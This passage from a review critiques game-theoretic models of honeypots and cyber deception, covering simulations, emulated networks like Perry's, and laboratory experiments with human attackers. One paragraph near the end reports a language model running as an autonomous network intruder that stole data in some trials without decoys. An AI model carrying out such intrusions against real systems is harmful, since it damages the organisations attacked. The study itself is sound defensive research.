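The attackers do not respond to the defence. Sophisticated ones attack 50% of the time and naive ones 90%, which comes to 74% of all potential attackers. In the equilibrium of the game, the type that is harder to deter attacks just often enough to justify a honeypot, and the other type stays away. The overall rate is therefore 3.3% if the sophisticated type is harder to deter and 5.3% if the naive type is. This range does not depend on the attackers' payoffs, so the simulated attackers attack at least 14 times as often as the theory predicts. (Legitimate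 visitors would change the equilibrium, but Commey and colleagues do not solve that version of the game.)

The paper could not have simulated an attacker who responds to the defender, because it gives no numbers for what attackers gain or lose. One of its experiments raises the cost of a honeypot. One of the theory's more surprising predictions is that doubling this cost would double the attack rate in equilibrium. But the attack rates are fixed inputs to the simulation, so raising the cost cannot change them.

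The strategies they compared do not come from the equilibrium either. Each one depends on the detector's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy that combines precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that raise an alert):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Five fixed rules deploy a honeypot if the detector's F1 score exceeds 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, respectively. A variable rule sets the probability of deployment according to the score. The F1 score measures the detector's overall performance, not whether a particular visitor is an attacker.

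The F1 score also depends heavily on how common attacks are. With the paper's error rates and the earlier example, in which 1% of visits are attacks, precision is 14% and recall is 78%, so the F1 score is only 23% and none of the fixed rules would ever deploy. The score passes 50% when attacks make up about 4% of events and 80% when they make up about 23%, but 90% is practically unattainable. A fixed rule therefore switches abruptly from never deploying to always deploying as attacks become more common. This may be why Commey and colleagues saw the fixed rules' payoffs fluctuate with the attack rate.

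The variable rule consistently did better than the fixed rules in the reported results, but the comparison omits the most obvious baseline, deploying a honeypot every time. In the simulation's payoff formulas, a honeypot prevents the whole loss from an attack even if the detector misses it. The defender's payoff from an undetected sophisticated attack is −2 with a honeypot and −50 without one. On average, deploying improves the defender's payoff by about 43 when the event is an attack and reduces it by 1 when the event is legitimate. Once attacks exceed about 2.3% of events, always deploying beats any rule that ignores individual alerts and deploys less often. The variable rule may have done better simply because it deployed some of the time when the fixed rules did not deploy at all.

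If a fixed rule had performed better, that would have been evidence against the variable rule. But the simulation doesn't test the game, because nothing in the simulation depends on the game's equilibrium.

### Attacks that stop within a few rounds

Park and Dagher simulate their equilibrium in a case study of a network with 15 nodes, 21 connections, and targets worth 15, 10 and 20. Two attackers enter at the same node, and the defender moves the honeypots after each round. In seven combinations of skills and targets, the defender stopped low-skilled attackers in the first round or just after their first move, mid-skilled ones in the second round, and high-skilled ones in the second or third, and no attacker succeeded after that.

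Park and Dagher explain that high-skilled attackers last longer because having more exploits gives them more paths. But two high-skilled attackers together failed in the second round, while a high-skilled attacker paired with a mid-skilled one lasted until the third. With only seven combinations, it is hard to know how much of the pattern comes from skill and how much from this particular network.

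The fall to zero is due in large part to the assumptions in the previous section. Attackers take the easiest path, which the defender can calculate, and a honeypot on that path always catches them. They also don't share what they learn or try a harder path just to be unpredictable. Under these conditions, almost any defender who learns should win within a few rounds.

In a second set of experiments, on networks of 100 nodes with at least 300 connections, Park and Dagher compared their equilibrium method with a greedy defender, which puts honeypots on the most valuable nodes, and a defender that places them at random. The equilibrium method did better overall, and its advantage grew in the second and third rounds. But it was the only one of the three that learned from earlier rounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the equilibrium and how much from learning.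 A fairer baseline would put a honeypot on the path each attacker used last time, or would update its beliefs in the same way as the equilibrium method and then place honeypots greedily.

Unlike the simulation of Commey and colleagues, this one could have produced results unfavourable to the method, and in one case it did. With a single honeypot, the equilibrium placement sometimes gave the defender a lower payoff than both baselines. Park and Dagher attribute this to the first round, when the defender assigns equal probability to every type of attacker. All the attackers in these experiments were high-skilled, so that prior was wrong. The experiments are therefore also a small test of misspecification, and they show that a wrong prior can cancel the benefit of optimising when resources are scarce.

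### Defending against attackers who make mistakes

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, studied misspecification directly. In their game, the defender chooses how often to place a decoy at each machine, and the attacker observes these probabilities and picks a target. They compared the Stackelberg strategy, which assumes a perfect best reply, with one that assumes quantal response. A quantal attacker chooses target *j*, with expected payoff $U_j$, with probability

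$$\sigma_j=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

The parameter *λ* measures how rational the attacker is. When *λ* is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as *λ* grows, its choices approach the best reply. When *λ* is 2, the attacker chooses a target that is half a point better than another about 2.7 times as often as the other.

The main network has 16 machines with real, publicly known flaws. Three have Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging library, and two are gateways with a set of flaws called Ripple20. Rahman and colleagues paired each of six values of *λ* for the attacker with each of the same six values assumed by the defender, which gives 36 combinations. They repeated these for two network sizes and two versions of the scoring system behind the payoffs, and the quantal strategy won in all 144 cases.

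The quantal strategy was certain to win in 24 of the 144 combinations, because the defender's assumed *λ* is the true one and the strategy is by definition the best possible against that attacker. In the other 120, the result was not guaranteed.

Rahman and colleagues had expected the quantal strategy to win by spreading decoys over more machines. In fact, on the 16-machine network with the newer scores, both strategies protect the same five machines with almost the same probabilities. The difference comes from ties. To find the Stackelberg strategy, the computer takes each target in turn, works out the best the defender can do while keeping that target a best reply for the attacker, and then picks the best of these results. At that point the attacker is often indifferent among several targets, and the calculation assumes it will pick the one that suits the defender best. A quantal attacker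 splits evenly among them, whatever the value of *λ*. If the defender's payoff is $D_{\text{best}}$ at the most favourable of the tied targets and $\bar{D}$ on average across all of them, the Stackelberg calculation overstates the defender's payoff against a highly rational quantal attacker by

$$\Delta=D_{\text{best}}-\bar{D}$$

In the previous section's two-server game, this is the difference between expected losses of 1.43 and 2.43. In the 16-machine game, the size of the error depends on CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of software flaws.

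| | CVSS version 3 | CVSS version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tied targets | 5 | 9 |
| Payoff the Stackelberg calculation promises | −76.9 | −63.1 |
| Payoff it delivers against quantal attackers | about −77.4 | about −80 |
| Quantal strategy (*λ* = 2) | −77.3 | −65.5 |
| Decoys placed uniformly at random | −97.8 | −84.5 |

With version 3, the quantal strategy gains between 0.03 and 0.49 points, with an average of 0.19, which is about 1% of what the Stackelberg strategy gains over random placement. The ties do much more harm with version 2. The Stackelberg strategy does only slightly better than random placement, and the quantal strategy recovers most of the difference.

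Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% from a separate experiment with 25 settings of the payoffs and costs, in which the quantal strategy again won every time. The consistent direction of the result is more informative than the size of the gains, because percentages depend on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. In the version 3 game, for example, the average payoff improves from −77.44 to −77.25, a gain of 0.2%. Adding 77 to all the defender's payoffs would leave both strategies unchanged but make the gain 43% (from −0.44 to −0.25). Rahman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs for each of the 25 settings, which may explain why their percentages are so large.

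The value of *λ* also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments with people in which *λ* was typically between 0.5 and 2, but those experiments used different games and payoffs. Here, an uncaught attack on the most valuable server is worth about 100 points to the attacker. An attacker with *λ* = 2 would choose one target about 22,000 times as often as another that is 5 points worse. Against the Stackelberg strategy, this attacker divides its attacks equally among the five tied machines and practically never chooses another. It is close to perfectly rational, except that it does not break ties in the defender's favour.

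The advice does not depend on evidence about human error, which makes it more convincing. Even an attacker who makes no mistakes has no reason to choose the machine the defender would prefer when several are equally attractive. A company with identical servers should not assume the attacker will choose that way. It can check whether its defense relies on this assumption by calculating what happens if the attacker splits attacks evenly among the servers.

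To see whether the advantage depends on quantal response, Rahman and colleagues fixed the quantal strategy at *λ* = 2 and tested it against 18 simulated attackers, many of which follow other rules. It did better than the Stackelberg strategy against 12 of them, about equally well against two and worse against four. Its largest gain, 1.08 points, was against an attacker that considers any target within half a point of the best and picks the one that hurts the defender most. The four losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, were against attackers that usually or always choose a single best target. The study did not include MATCH, a robust method that limits the harm when an attacker deviates from its best reply and would have been a stronger rival than the Stackelberg strategy.

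All of these attackers are programs. The study shows that the quantal strategy guards against several kinds of error in the model with little downside, but it provides no evidence about which kind of attacker a company will face. Rahman and colleagues suggest that future work estimate *λ* from records of real attacks.

### Are the payoffs arbitrary?

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, criticise earlier signalling games, including Carroll and Grosu's, for using "abstract normalized constants" as payoffs. This matters most for forecasts, because each side's payoffs in a mixed equilibrium determine how often the other side acts. Rates predicted from invented payoffs therefore have no empirical basis.

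Xu and colleagues avoid exact numbers for some of their assumptions by stating them as inequalities. For example, they assume that an attack on a busy-looking honeypot is worth more to the defender than an attack on an idle-looking one, even after subtracting the extra running cost. Conclusions that depend only on these inequalities hold for many networks, but they still had to choose numbers to recommend a particular share of honeypots.

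Hossain and Calboreanu instead tie the payoffs to data. They use the 2023 attacks on two casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment, to decide when a defender should automatically isolate its network. From CVSS they take a score for how easy the attack was and convert it into a 73.9% chance of success. They then estimate the loss with FAIR, a method that draws thousands of possible outcomes from ranges for the frequency and cost of incidents. The average is $92.58 million a year. Isolating the network costs $15 million in their model, so it is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds

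$$\mu^*=\frac{15}{0.739\times 92.58}\approx 21.9\%$$

The $15 million used as the cost of isolating a network is an estimate of the ransom Caesars paid. If isolation cost $45 million, the threshold would rise to about 66%. The loss estimate already includes the 73.9% chance of success, so the formula counts that chance twice. Using the average loss per successful attack implied by the paper's ranges, about $113.5 million, would lower the threshold to 18%. CVSS rates how easy a flaw is to exploit, and dividing that rating by its maximum does not make it a probability.

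The threshold does not include the attacker's payoffs. Hossain and Calboreanu also estimate these, at $15 million to $30 million for a successful extortion and $50,000 to $250,000 for the attacker's expenses, but changing these figures would not change the decision. In their simulation, security events arrive at about 50 per second, an attack adds 30 per second for 40 seconds, and the program isolates the network 23 seconds after the attack begins. The attacker follows a script and cannot slow down to avoid notice. The simulation tests an alarm with a cost-based threshold, and its result does not depend on the game.

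Collins and colleagues also recommend building models on standards such as CVSS, because the parameters then have a known source. This makes a model easier to reproduce and criticise, but it leaves many choices to the researcher. In Rahman and colleagues' study, switching from CVSS version 3 to version 2 raised the error in the Stackelberg calculation from half a point to about 17 points, although the machines and their flaws were the same. Rahman and colleagues also chose their own multipliers for captured and escaped attackers and their own costs for decoys and attacks.

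One of their formulas seems to work against its stated purpose. It includes a larger constant for physical equipment than for ordinary computers, to reflect the greater consequences of an attack on it. But the constant is positive, and more negative values mean more valuable machines. An Exchange email server and a VeraEdge sensor platform with identical scores for impact and exploit probability get raw values of −0.78 and +0.63, so the physical device is rated as less valuable.

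Public scores and loss data can improve estimates of the defender's payoffs, which were already easier to estimate than the attacker's. CVSS describes a software flaw, and the same flaw may be very valuable to a spy but useless to a spammer. To learn what attackers value, researchers would have to observe which targets attackers choose when they have several, and how much effort and risk they accept to reach them.

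### Consistency, sensitivity and computing time

Simulation is a good way to check whether a model is internally consistent. Before studying new attackers, Rahman and colleagues exactly reproduced the published payoffs of an earlier 8-machine game. A similar check might have caught the mistake in Xu and colleagues' second example, which recommends a share of honeypots that is worse than another share under the paper's own equations.

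A simulation can also reveal consequences that are hard to see in the formulas. In the 8-machine game with version 3 scores, putting every decoy at the most valuable machine gives the defender −106.5, which is worse than placing decoys at random (−87.0), because the attacker targets other machines. The most harmful attacker in that game is one who makes a moderate number of mistakes. The defender's best payoff is −47.3 when *λ* is 0.1, −51.2 when it is 0.5, and −48.9 against a perfect best reply. These results describe the model, but researchers could look for the same patterns in real attacks.

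Sensitivity tests show which assumptions a recommendation depends on. Park and Dagher varied *α*, which sets how much of a target's value is shared by the nodes leading to it. At 0.3 or below, the best plan is to place no honeypots. Between 0.4 and 0.8, honeypots are worthwhile and the defender's payoff is fairly stable, and above 0.8 it falls again. Their other experiments used 0.4, close to the point where honeypots stop being worthwhile, and nobody has measured *α* for a real network. Rahman and colleagues' ranking of machines was less sensitive to assumptions. When they removed each machine in turn to see how much it mattered, the same five ranked highest, in the same order, under the Stackelberg strategy and at three values of *λ*, so a company could decide what to protect first without knowing how rational its attackers are.

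Computing time is the only property a simulation measures directly, because it runs the same program a defender would use. As Park and Dagher's networks grew to 500 nodes, solving for the equilibrium took an increasing share of the computing time, though the total stayed near one second. Rahman and colleagues solved their 16-machine game in under a second from 50 different starting points, and left larger networks for later work.

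A strategy that loses in a simulation built on its own assumptions is probably not worth trying on real machines, but winning there is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites a test of CybORG, a training environment for automated defence that has both a simulator and an emulator running real software. Strategies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time in the emulator, although CybORG's designers had built the two to correspond. *Perry* (2025), which describes a platform for testing decoys on emulated networks, reports that how well a deception works can depend greatly on small details of how the defender implements it, which formulas like those in this section leave out.

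## Emulated networks: running the strategies on real software

Emulation replaces many of those formulas with running software. Researchers build a copy of a network from virtual machines or containers (isolated software packages that share one physical computer), install real services and a real detector, and run real attack tools against them. The detector's rules determine whether a scan raises an alert, and an exploit works only if the program it targets is vulnerable. Commands take time and sometimes fail. Every exploit worked in the simulation by Reti and colleagues, but in one of the emulated networks in *Perry*, two scripted attackers reached only 66% of their goals even without decoys.

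Such tests are rare, partly because they are slow. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) notes that a simulation runs in milliseconds. A single step on Hammar's copies lasts 30 seconds, which is too slow for learning a strategy in practice. Hammar and Rolf Stadler, at KTH in Stockholm, therefore learn strategies in simulation. They use the copy beforehand to measure the numbers the simulation needs, and afterwards to test the learned strategies.

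### Measuring what an intrusion looks like

In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) emulate a network of 31 devices, including web servers, databases and a gateway to the internet. The detector is Snort, a widely used program that checks traffic against attack signatures. About 20 emulated clients arrive in each 30-second step and use randomly chosen services. Their connections lose 0.1% of packets, with occasional bursts of heavier loss, in line with measurements on real networks.

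In the game, the attacker decides when to start and stop an intrusion. In between, a script runs commands picked at random from a list of scans, password-guessing attacks and known exploits. The defender has seven responses and must use them in a fixed order. It begins by revoking user certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, then drops traffic that triggers alerts, one priority level at a time. The last response closes the gateway, which ends any intrusion but also cuts off every client. The game's penalty for closing the gateway needlessly is seven times the penalty for revoking certificates needlessly.

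To estimate the distribution of alerts, Hammar and Stadler collected measurements from 23,000 steps, or about eight days of network time, both with and without an intruder. For each step they added up Snort's alerts, weighted by priority, then fitted separate curves to the totals with and without an intruder. In both curves, most of the probability lies below 1,000, so a low total is weak evidence either way. Totals well above 1,000 are much more common during an intrusion, which makes a very high total strong evidence of an attack.

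The defender uses Bayes' rule to update its belief that an intrusion is under way, based on the heights of the two curves at the observed total. Before each update, it also adjusts this belief for the chance that an intrusion has just begun. Suppose that totals above 1,000 occur in 20% of steps with an intruder and 2% of steps without one. One such total raises a belief of 10% to about 53%, and a second in a row raises it to about 92%. As with repeated probes of a honeypot, the second jump is justified only if the errors are independent, but one client's large backup can raise the totals for several steps.

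Rare totals are hard to measure from Hammar and Stadler's 23,000 steps. If ordinary traffic exceeds a total only 0.1% of the time, they would have seen this at most about 23 times. It would still happen about three times a day, because a day has 2,880 steps. The observed cases would also all come from synthetic clients, which never install a new application or run a yearly audit, so a real company would probably see more false alarms than the curve predicts.

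### Solving the game

The game is zero-sum, and the attacker sees everything, including the defender's alerts and past responses. Hammar justifies both assumptions as cautious, since a defender rarely knows what an attacker wants or can see. The second assumption is also realistic for some insiders. Within the model, the equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees the defender a minimum average payoff against any attacker.

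Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender always has a best reply in which it uses the next response once its belief that an intrusion is under way passes a threshold. These thresholds never fall as the responses become more drastic. The proof requires, roughly, that higher alert totals always point more strongly to an intrusion, and the measured curves nearly satisfy this. The attacker's best reply also uses thresholds, starting an intrusion when the defender is unlikely to respond and breaking it off when a response is likely. The computer therefore has to find only seven thresholds for the defender and 14 for the attacker.

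Hammar and Stadler found the strategies by running 500 rounds of a version of fictitious play, the learning process that Xu and colleagues also used. The results settled after about 100 rounds. To check how close the strategies were to equilibrium, Hammar and Stadler measured how much either side could still gain by switching to a best reply, and this gain fell close to zero.

In the solved game, the defender does worst when it puts the chance of an intrusion at around 25%. Hammar and Stadler explain that the attacker benefits from the defender's uncertainty, but that a belief near 50% would lead the defender to use up its responses before the attack begins. This forecast applies only to an attacker who can read the defender's logs, because an outsider never sees the defender's belief and so cannot wait for it to reach 25%.

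### How the strategy did on the copy

After every round of learning, Hammar and Stadler played 500 episodes in the simulation and five on the copy. They report the defender's scores only as curves, and describe its performance on the copy as almost the same as in the simulation. The gap is apparently much smaller than the one between CybORG's simulator and its emulator.

A small gap is less surprising here, because Hammar and Stadler fitted their simulation to measurements from the emulated network they tested on. They report that the game's equations also determine, in both the simulation and the emulated network, whether a response ends the intrusion and what payoff the defender receives. The emulated network affects the score mainly through its alerts. The close match is therefore good evidence that the two curves describe Snort's alerts well enough for this purpose, but weak evidence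 that the responses would stop a real intruder as often as the model assumes.

Hammar also recommends revising the simulation and repeating the process until the strategy does well on the copy. This is sensible engineering, but after several revisions the copy is no longer an independent test. A second copy with different services and attack scripts would be a better test.

Hammar and Stadler compared the learned strategy with three others. One responds to any alert, one responds when Snort has dropped 100 packets, and one knows in advance when the intrusion will start, which no real defender could. Intrusions lasted an average of two steps (about a minute) under the learned strategy and three steps under the Snort rule. They lasted almost no time under the any-alert rule, but only because it tended to use all seven responses before an intrusion began. The learned strategy blocked the most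 attacker traffic and slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule.

A competent defender might use the Snort rule, unlike many baselines in simulation studies. The comparison still favours the learned strategy, because the algorithm tuned it to the game's payoffs and this attacker's behaviour, while the Snort rule's limit stayed fixed at 100 packets. Tuning that limit in the same way would show how much of the improvement comes from game theory and how much from having measured the alerts.

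The algorithm sets when the attacker on the emulated network starts and stops, so the timing is not evidence of when other attackers would act. The emulated attacker also cannot choose quieter tools. A patient intruder who avoids noisy scans would produce a different pattern of alerts over time, and the defender's belief would rise more slowly than the model predicts. Hammar and Stadler did not try the strategy on the original network, for safety reasons.

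### From one alarm to 64 servers

The 31-device game treats the whole network as either under attack or not. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) lets the defender respond separately on each of 64 servers. The defender can move a server to another zone of the network, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down, or revoke access to it. If there are ten zones, and each server may or may not have been discovered and compromised, the network has about 10<sup>102</sup> possible states.

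They make the problem manageable by splitting it into one small game per server and proving that the best replies in the small games combine into a best reply for the whole network. This time they measured alerts for 10,000 steps and estimated separate curves for each server. The curves differ considerably because the servers run different services. Most alert totals are below 300, so a limit suited to the whole network would work poorly for any one server.

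The proof depends on the strong assumption that breaking into one server does not change the attacker's chances on any other. In the attack graphs of Durkota and colleagues, by contrast, an intruder uses each machine to reach the next. Attack scripts can follow the same simplified rules as the model, so running the strategy on real software does not remove this assumption.

### Defenders whose model is wrong

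Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, study defenders who misunderstand the game. Their example is NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers at first took it for ransomware, so many organisations prepared for extortion when the attackers wanted to cause damage.

In their game, each player considers a set of possible models, and the true one may not be in the set. Bayes' rule then cannot lead the player to the truth. Instead, the player's belief gradually concentrates on the models that fit the evidence best, meaning those with the smallest discrepancy *K*:

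$$K(\bar\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(o\mid\theta)}{P(o\mid\bar\theta)}\right]$$

Here *θ* is the true model, $\bar\theta$ is a candidate, and the average is over the alerts that the true model produces. Suppose 30% of steps are noisy, but the defender considers only 10% and 40% possible. The discrepancy is about 0.15 for 10% and 0.02 for 40%, so the defender ends up believing 40%.

If both players' behaviour settles, the result is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*. Each player does the best it can given its beliefs and its limited ability to plan ahead, and its beliefs are the best fit to what it observes. This equilibrium becomes a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if the best-fitting models predict the observations exactly and both players can plan indefinitely far ahead. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a more plausible forecast than the usual equilibrium because it does not require attackers to know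 the true game. But it is harder to test, since a researcher has to know which models the attackers considered.

Hammar and colleagues emulated a network with 64 servers and took about 100,000 alert measurements from it. They tested the method in five scenarios, four of them in simulation. The defender's losses grew as its beliefs about the number of clients, or about how far ahead the attacker planned, moved further from the truth. The defender identified the number of clients after 18 steps when that number stayed fixed, but its belief never settled when the number changed at every step.

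Only the fifth scenario ran on the copy. The attacker attacked at every step, whatever the defender did, and the pattern of alerts changed after 50 steps. Before the change, a medium-priority alert was three times as likely to come from the attacker's activity as from a client's (30% against 10%). Afterwards the reverse was true, so the defender had to stop treating these alerts as a sign of attack. Hammar and colleagues compared their method with Snort set to block traffic at either high-priority or medium-priority alerts. Their method was among the best at both sparing clients and blocking the attacker, while each Snort setting did well at only one.

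The defender considered only two possible models, the pattern before the change and the pattern after it. The run on real software therefore shows that the defender can notice a change it has prepared for. The case that motivated the work, where the true pattern is not among the defender's models, appears only in the simulations.

### The same decoys against different attackers

Hammar and Stadler vary the defender's strategy and keep the attack scripts much the same. The experiments in *Perry* also vary the attackers, covering 55 combinations of five attackers, four main deception strategies and five networks of 20 to 50 machines. Two of the attackers imitate real attack groups, and two of the networks imitate those of real victims, the credit bureau Equifax and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline.

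The layered deception strategy adds decoy machines filled with fake data and plants login credentials that open them. On the Equifax network, it caused a 49% delay for an attacker that copies the steps of the 2017 breach. That attacker breaks into web servers, collects any credentials it finds and tries them all, so it wastes time on the planted ones. The same decoys delayed a second attacker by only about 3%. This attacker knows the layout of the network and goes straight to the valuable machines, and touched the decoys only after it had stolen all the data.

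Most attackers still reached their goals when the decoys only delayed them. To protect the data, the defender usually had to detect contact with a decoy and respond to it. The next table shows the share of its goals, averaged over three runs, reached by an attacker that follows each path through the network to its end before trying another. In the last column, software on every machine also watches for programs that use a decoy.

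| Network | No decoys | Layered decoys | Layered decoys with monitoring on every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 100% | 86% | 3% |
| Colonial Pipeline | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Office building | 66% | 66% | 6% |
| Star (every machine directly exposed) | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Chain (each machine holds a login for another) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

On the chain network, layered decoys without the extra monitoring cut the success rate of an attacker modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group from 100% to zero. The attacker in the table still reached every goal against the same defence.

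Many of the games in earlier sections represent a honeypot's effect with a single number, or treat the honeypot as always working. Suppose a theft normally takes 60 minutes and the security team needs 75 minutes to respond. With the two delays on the Equifax network, the first attacker would need 89 minutes and the second about 62, so the team would arrive in time for the first and about 13 minutes too late for the second. A game that used the average delay, about 26%, would put both thefts at just over 75 minutes and wrongly predict that the team arrives in time for both.

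A Bayesian game can represent this by making a decoy's effect depend on the attacker's type. The types would have to describe how an attacker searches and what it already knows, and the usual division into sophisticated and naive attackers does not capture either. The effect would also have to depend on the network and the monitoring. An average over today's attackers may overstate the protection, because attackers can change their methods. If decoys become common, attackers have more reason to learn a network's layout before they begin.

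The defender can use a well-informed attacker's knowledge against them. On the Colonial Pipeline network, a version of layered deception that leaked a false map slowed this attacker by about 55%. When the defender also concentrated the decoys near the physical equipment, the attacker slowed by a factor of about 3.2. Signalling games predict this kind of effect, but the attacker's program treats the map as accurate, whereas a Bayesian attacker would also consider why it had been so easy to find.

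*Perry* presents these results as illustrations and notes that it cannot test attackers nobody has foreseen. Network size is also a limit, since the paper estimates that repeating the experiments on 10,000 machines would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. However, its early tests suggest that results from small networks can carry over to larger ones.

One attacker, the early-2025 language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was connected to the network and chose its own commands. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of the 30 trials with them, which covered three deception strategies. In the trials with decoys, it spent 88% to 92% of its commands on decoy machines. The theft figures are limited evidence that decoys prevent theft, because the model usually failed even without them. If decoys made no difference, both successes would still fall in the ten trials without decoys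 about 6% of the time. The share of commands spent on decoys is stronger evidence that they work, at least against a model much weaker than current ones. Nobody had solved a game for these networks beforehand, so the model's choices can't be compared with an equilibrium forecast.

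## Laboratory experiments with people as attackers

In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs, so they can calculate the equilibrium before anyone plays and then compare it with what people choose. With real intruders, they would have to estimate the payoffs, and if the prediction failed, they couldn't tell whether the theory or the estimate was wrong.

### Two sites and one guard

In the honeypot game of Commey and colleagues, the equilibrium attack rate depends on the defender's payoffs and the prior, and very little on the attacker's potential gains. *Bilateral Conflict* (Holt and Palfrey, 2022) tested this kind of prediction with 96 students. The attacker chooses one of two sites to attack, and the defender chooses one to guard. In one version, attacking site 1 earns 6 points if it is guarded and 12 if it isn't, while attacking site 2 earns 4 if guarded and 7 if not. The defender loses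 whatever the attacker gains. Each pair of students played 20 rounds with these payoffs and 20 with lower payoffs at site 1. The students saw neutral labels instead of "attack" and "guard", and each point was worth ten cents.

If the payoffs at site 1 rise by 4, from 2 and 8 to 6 and 12, the equilibrium rate of attacks there stays at 33%, although most people would expect it to rise. The attack rate has to keep the defender indifferent between guarding the sites, and guarding the right one still saves the defender as much as before. The defender guards site 1 more often, which exactly cancels its extra attraction. If the payoffs instead double from 3 and 6 to 6 and 12, the equilibrium attack rate at site 1 falls from 50% to 33%.

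| Payoffs at site 1 (guarded, unguarded) | Equilibrium forecast of attacks there | Quantal response forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 33% | 36% | 33% |
| 3, 6 | 50% | 41% | 49% |
| 6, 12 | 33% | 59% | 59% and 63% (two groups) |

In both comparisons, the students attacked site 1 more often when its payoff was higher. The equilibrium forecast was almost exactly right for the two low-payoff versions and badly wrong for the high-payoff version. A researcher who had run only one of the low-payoff versions might have concluded that the theory works.

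The third column comes from a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which both players make the same kind of imperfect choices as the quantal attackers of Rahman and colleagues, and each has correct beliefs about how often the other makes each choice. Holt and Palfrey set the rationality parameter *λ* at 0.7 to fit the same data, so the close match in the table is partly due to that fitting. But they also prove that in this equilibrium attacks on site 1 must rise in the first comparison whatever *λ* is, a prediction the data could have contradicted. In the second comparison, the forecast of a rise holds only if *λ* is not too high.

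In equilibrium, a defender facing the high payoffs guards site 1 in 89% of rounds, but defenders in the first group guarded it in 81%. At that rate, an attack on site 1 earns about 7.1 on average and an attack on site 2 about 6.4, so attackers were right to prefer site 1.

The equilibrium strategy was still a decent one for the defender. A defender who guards site 1 in 89% of rounds loses 6.67 on average, whatever the attacker does. The defenders lost about 6.85 at the observed rates, assuming the two players' choices were independent. They would have lost only about 6.4 against these attackers by always guarding site 1, but an attacker who noticed could have switched to site 2 and earned 7.

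Researchers usually have to infer what attackers value from their choices. Holt and Palfrey treated the payoffs of 7 and 4 at site 2 as unknown and estimated them from the students' choices. Assuming quantal response, they got 7.1 and 3.7, which are statistically indistinguishable from the true payoffs. They got 7.6 and 3.1 when they assumed a Nash equilibrium. Estimates of attackers' payoffs that assume Nash equilibrium may therefore be biased, even with plenty of data.

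Yang and colleagues (2013) tested quantal response as a basis for advising defenders. They designed patrols for three teams covering eight gates at Los Angeles airport, using a *λ* of 0.76 from an earlier study, and forty online workers played the attacker. In most cases, the patrols designed for a quantal attacker stopped more attacks than patrols based on other assumptions about human behaviour. Some evidence is consistent with equilibrium, however. A model of rebel attacks on oil facilities in Africa by Blair and colleagues predicts that rebels will mostly attack pipelines rather than the more valuable refineries, because governments guard the refineries. Records of attacks match this prediction, but they cannot establish whether a quantal response model would fit better.

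People can also look as if they are following an equilibrium when they are not. In *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017), 927 online workers defended a network against a program. When the payoffs were certain, 65% of them chose to monitor the network in the first round, close to the equilibrium's 67%. But each person had made only one choice, so the figure does not show that anyone was randomising. When the outcome of monitoring an attack was a gamble with the same average payoff, the share rose to between 72% and 75%, although the equilibrium was unchanged. Over 100 rounds, defenders facing a program that played the equilibrium strategy averaged 67 points, as predicted, because that strategy gives defenders the same expected score whatever they do.

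### Learning to avoid decoys

Most attackers do not know the defender's probabilities and have to learn them by trial and error. In *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues had 304 online workers play 50 rounds of a game, choosing in each round to attack one of five computers or pass. The screen showed the gain from attacking each computer if it was real and the loss if it was a honeypot. Computer 4, for example, offered a gain of 15 or a loss of 5, and computer 2 a gain or loss of 20. After each attack, players learned only their own result.

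Each player faced one of three defences. The fixed defence put honeypots on computers 2 and 5 in every round. The "static equilibrium" defence picked its honeypot locations at random from a fixed set of combinations. The adaptive defence favoured computers where honeypots had often caught the player, and gave extra weight to computers where it had rarely placed one.

| Defence | Expected score of a perfect attacker | Average score of the players |
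|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 750 | 612 |
| Static equilibrium | 447 | 248 |
| Adaptive | Not given | 173 |

The players quickly found a good target against the fixed defence. Against the random defence, they did better than the 112 or so expected from choosing computers blindly, but few settled on computer 4, the best target. The adaptive defence gained a clear advantage only after 20 rounds or more, so an intruder who made only two or three attempts would not have faced it.

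Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that defences must adapt, but their comparison is unfair to game theory because the static defence is not an equilibrium of the game participants saw. In a mixed equilibrium, every computer an attacker might choose has the same expected payoff. Against this defence, attacking computer 4 yields an average of 8.9 per round, and the next best choice yields 5.5. A defender who expected rational attackers would therefore protect computer 4 every time. The static defence's probabilities give four of the computers equal expected payoffs before subtracting the cost of attacking, which ranges from 5 to 20, so the calculation seems to have left that cost out.

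Including the cost gives a much better defence within the same budget. The defender can protect computers 1, 3 and 4 together in 47% of rounds, computers 2 and 5 in 39%, and other pairs in the rest. An attacker could then expect no more than about 3 points per round from any computer, or about 150 points in total, which is less than the 173 that players averaged against the adaptive defence. The adaptive defence has the advantage of not needing to know what attackers want. But it chooses its honeypots by a deterministic rule, so an attacker who knew the rule could predict them. The players did not know the rule, so their average does not limit what such an attacker could score.

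### Real flaws and fake flags

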